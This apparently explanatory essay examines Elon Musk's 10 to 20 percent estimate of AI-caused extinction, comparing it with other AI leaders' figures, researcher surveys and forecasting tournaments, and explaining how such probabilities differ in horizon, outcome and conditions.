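Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) pointed out that Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI when he told the audience in Riyadh about the 10 to 20 percent risk. Growiec and Prettner make the same complaint about several heads of AI companies, who give high estimates of doom and carry on building. Musk's position is consistent if he believes that the risk would be no lower without him. But someone who believed he was there to make AI safer would presumably run an unusually careful company. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) referred to discussions of safety at xAI "or the lack thereof".

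In July 2026, Musk made his most concrete safety proposal, which was that leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and give competitors a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company failed to address a problem that others had flagged. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wanted this to start immediately. Rivals have the expertise to review each other's models, which Musk doubts that officials have, and they have a strong incentive to find faults.

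Musk recorded the interview on a Monday, and within days OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. The review before release that Musk proposed could have come too late to prevent it. xAI also wasn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats. Musk was asking for more than the forum does, since its members don't show each other unreleased models.

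On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed, and newspapers reported the two endorsements together (e.g. Bates, 2026, *'Dario is right'*; Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). But only Altman made a promise, which was to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argued that Musk gave up nothing by agreeing, and noted five days later that neither man had defended the position after President Trump rejected it.

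Musk's dealings with Anthropic are just as hard to reconcile. In July he called it the leader in AI and said he would never cut it off in a way that hurt it badly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). In November he was selling the company computing power while mocking its fears about AI. Supplying a cautious rival might be a sensible way to lower the risk if he valued its caution, but his mockery suggests that the sale was only business.

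The best defence of Musk is that he wants everyone to slow down together and sees no point in doing it alone. That would explain how he can agree with Amodei and keep building. It doesn't explain why he held back from easier steps that his competitors had already taken, such as joining the forum or matching Altman's promise on evaluators, since neither would have required xAI to stop training models.

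## How does the estimate compare with those of other AI leaders and experts?

Some other people who build AI also see a sizeable chance that it ends in disaster. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is higher than any figure Musk has given since 2024, but it covers a different outcome. The table lists some of the best-known estimates.

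| Person | Figure | Date | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | above zero | October 2025 | not defined | not stated | not stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | above zero | February 2024 | not defined | not stated | not stated |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | 2011 | extinction or human suffering | about a year after human-level AI | human-level AI, badly made |
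| Geoffrey Hinton, own view | above 50% | June 2024 | "existential threat" | not stated | not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, adjusted view | 10–20% | June 2024, repeated in 2026 | AI takeover or extinction | "coming decades" | not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% | July 2023 | it "turns out catastrophic" | a decade for one input | none; includes the chance of human-level AI |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity | not stated | not stated |
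| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | all humans killed | ten years | no proper safeguards, in one report |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | October 2026 | not defined | not stated | superintelligence is built |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | undated | not defined | 100 years | not stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | undated | not defined | not stated | not stated |
| Paul Christiano | 20% and 46% | April 2023 | most humans die; future irreversibly messed up | ten years after powerful AI | powerful AI is built |

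Amodei's outcome could include a lasting dictatorship or a pandemic that most people survive, so he may well think extinction less likely than Musk does. Altman called the risk big enough to take seriously and Hassabis called it worth researching very carefully, but neither gave a number. Legg gave his range in a 2011 interview, before the advances in neural networks that led to today's AI, though some lists date it to 2025. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

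Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on giving AI the right goals, gave the estimate closest to what Musk told Ted Cruz. Both men were talking about everyone dying within about a decade. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered the current risk low and that his figure applied "without proper safeguards". If so, his estimate of what will happen could be lower.

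The researchers at the extremes differ by more than their percentages suggest. Yampolskiy told Business Insider that Musk's figure was too low, and has put his own at 99.99 percent, according to Axios. Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, rejects the 99.999 percent figure that Hinton had attributed to Yudkowsky, calling it "an insane degree of confidence". A probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, and 99.99 percent means odds of 9,999 to 1, so Yudkowsky at 95 percent is closer in odds to Musk than to Yampolskiy.

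In 2024, LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping people out. Axios quoted him in September 2026 as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The later claim is much weaker, because someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 10 percent chance could agree with it and still put the chance of doom at 1 percent.

### Hinton's two estimates

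Hinton's numbers matter most here because Musk borrowed the 10–20 percent figure from him. In a question-and-answer session released in June 2024 by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He arrived at 10 to 20 percent by taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

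Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of more than 50 percent is based on his own reasoning alone. His estimate of 10 to 20 percent also takes into account what other informed people think. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives only the higher figure, and news articles almost always give only the lower one.

It isn't clear where Musk got the range. 凤凰网 reports that Hinton first gave a figure of about 10 percent in 2023 and raised it a year later. In February 2024, a month before the Abundance Summit, Hinton lectured at Oxford on how to stop AI from taking control and wiping out humanity (University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024)). But Hinton himself seems to have first used "10 to 20 percent" that June, after Musk had credited him with it. Musk may have heard it in private, or he may have half-remembered the 10 percent, which would fit his "or something like that".

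By April 2025, Hinton was citing Musk. He told CBS that he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10 to 20 percent, which he called a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). But Hinton was giving the chance that AI takes over, while Musk gives that range for the end of humanity and considers loss of control more likely than not. Judging by these statements, they disagree a great deal about the future despite using the same range.

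Hinton's range has barely changed since, but he now thinks a catastrophe could come sooner. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he said that 10 percent didn't seem unreasonable, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. He also said he used to expect any such catastrophe in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). The article attributes Hubinger's estimate to his former colleague Jacob Coxon. A month before the *Newsnight* interview, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reported.

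Hinton keeps the percentage fixed but says the danger is nearer. If 10 percent used to cover 30 years and now covers ten, the risk per year has tripled, and someone updating a forecast would probably mention that. This suggests that he uses the percentage mainly to convey how serious the risk is.

Adopting a figure that someone has already adjusted for other people's views hides the reasoning behind it. If, for example, Hinton's own estimate were 50 percent, the people he knows averaged 5 percent, and he settled on 15, he would be giving his own estimate a weight of about 22 percent and theirs about 78 percent. Anyone who adopted the 15 because Hinton understands neural networks would mostly be adopting his acquaintances' opinion. Adjusting for disagreement can be sensible, since Hinton knows that other experts have looked at similar evidence. But if everybody reports only adjusted figures,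 and then adjusts to everyone else's, the numbers converge even though nobody has learned anything.

This is also why two matching numbers may amount to one piece of evidence. Suppose a listener and two experts she trusts completely all start at 5 percent, and each expert reaches 15 percent on entirely separate evidence. Going from 5 to 15 percent multiplies the odds of doom by about 3.4, so the listener should multiply by 3.4 twice and end up at about 37 percent. If the second expert only repeated the first one's number, the listener should stop at 15 percent. Musk's agreement with Hinton is much closer to repetition, and Hinton's later agreement with Musk adds no evidence unless one of them had new reasons.

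### Why similar numbers can disagree

In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes her answer as "like 20 percent or something". Musk also gave Cruz a figure of 20 percent, but his covered ten years at most, while hers covered about 77. Her estimate was also for a broader event, since AI could kill her without killing everyone.

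To compare figures with different time horizons, one can convert each into a yearly risk. If p is the total probability and t the number of years, the constant yearly risk r is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

Two people who both put the risk at 20 percent can differ about sevenfold in the annual risk they imply, depending on the period they have in mind. If the risk is constant, 20 percent over ten years comes to about 2.2 percent a year, and 20 percent over 75 years to about 0.3 percent a year. At 2.2 percent a year, the total risk over 75 years would be 81 percent. The risk almost certainly isn't constant, since most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence.

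The conditions attached to an estimate can make as much difference. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 50 percent if superintelligence is built. If there were an even chance of that, his overall figure would be 25 percent, not far above Musk's. But Musk has no doubt that superintelligence is coming, and on that assumption Irving's figure stays near 50 percent, two and a half to five times Musk's.

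Hinton's higher estimate probably has an unstated condition or a long horizon too. In June 2024 he also said there was "a 50-50 chance" of AI becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The total risk over those 20 years could exceed 50 percent only if smarter AI were certain to be fatal, and quickly, and less capable AI added some risk, but Hinton has never sounded that certain.

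Bengio's 20 percent already includes the chance that human-level AI arrives, so multiplying by that chance again would count it twice. The two inputs he made public multiply to more than 25 percent, so he must have either thought that AI or its users could turn against humanity without causing a catastrophe, or allowed for something else that lowered the total.

Christiano avoided most of these problems in his 2023 essay on what he means by doom. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete and gave his probabilities for the ten years after somebody builds it. He put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20 percent, with 11 percent from an AI takeover and 9 percent from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 46 percent, with 22 percent from a takeover, the same 9 percent from mass deaths without one,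 and 15 percent from other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia.

Breaking the estimate into those parts shows where others disagree. Christiano thought that half of AI takeovers would leave most people alive. Musk has to be more optimistic than that. If the chance that AI takes control is just over 50 percent and the chance of extinction is 10 to 20 percent, then roughly 60 to 80 percent of takeovers must leave survivors. Christiano said his numbers were guesses, and even his clearest category is "most humans die", which isn't the same as extinction.

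### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

A list of famous people's estimates overrepresents people with strong opinions. The largest survey to ask about extinction partly avoids this problem. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those it contacted. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median was 5 percent.

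Musk's range contains the mean answer, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up. The typical respondent gave 5 percent, a quarter to a half of Musk's estimate, for a broader outcome over 100 years. The gap is far wider per year, because Musk gave Cruz a ten-year horizon. The typical answer averages about 0.05 percent a year, while Musk's averages about 1 to 2 percent, or 20 to 40 times as much.

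The researchers' answers weren't especially consistent either. When AI Impacts asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median rose to 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability should have been no higher than the probability from all causes. The groups were made up of different people, but the most likely explanation is that describing a specific mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. Nobody knows how the 85 percent who didn't respond would have answered. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, or busy ones less likely.

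A similar survey in 2022 had 738 respondents and a response rate of about 17 percent. If Anyone Builds It reports that 48 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The median answer was 5 percent. Both figures are accurate. People answer in round numbers, and the median fell just below the group who said 10 percent or more.

Forecasters with a good record have given much lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well, and 80 experts on various risks volunteered to spend months making and debating forecasts. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The gap between the two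 groups barely narrowed during the tournament.

Their record since then counts somewhat against the lower figure. Both groups also predicted nearer events, and the superforecasters gave AI only about a 2 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it about 9 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. A forecaster who expected slow progress had an extra reason to think extinction by 2100 was unlikely, though underestimating the speed of progress isn't the same as underestimating the danger.

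A newer survey's figures seem closer to Musk's, but they measure the risk of catastrophic harm, not extinction. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause such harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carried on as they were. The experts gave 21.5 percent for harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 percent for harm from false information. Axios printed the results in its article on how AI could kill everyone, where a reader could easily take them for estimates of extinction. False information might do catastrophic damage to a society, but hardly anyone expects it to wipe out humanity within five years.

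### Should anyone quote a p(doom)?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific and only wanted to point out a serious risk. He added that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

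Huang is right that no scientific method produces the number, and Hinton has said much the same. The bus argument does require the risk to be more than tiny, because people willingly board buses that have a tiny chance of crashing. But it can hold even if the estimate is far too high. If the chance of a crash were the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, about one in 260, most passengers would still choose not to board.

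Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, declined to give a number. Asked for the odds in August 2026, she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that was "just me guessing" (Royle 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Her caution avoids false precision, which is a problem when journalists put a gut feeling next to a survey median as though both were measurements. Isaac King's complaint that the term is vague also applies to most rows of the table above.

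Yudkowsky's side instead complains that a single probability treats the future as something that happens to people. If Anyone Builds It argues for giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think disaster is unavoidable, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If listeners confuse the two, they may give up on a problem they could have solved. Musk's figure has this weakness, because he could say "10 or 20 percent" whether he believes the risk is 5 percent if the companies slow down together and 20 percent if they race, or believes that slowing down makes no difference.

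That is a good argument for asking people for more numbers, but a poor one for no longer asking. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both truthfully say "not zero", though they disagree about almost everything that matters here. Percentages make that disagreement visible and let other people check what would follow from them, as the economists did with Musk's gamble. They also make people easier to hold to account, because others can ask why an estimate changed. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) had risen from about 20 percent to over 80 in two years.

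People who decline to give a number still have a rough estimate. Ibrahim, for example, signed the 2023 statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She would hardly have signed it if she thought the chance was one in a billion.
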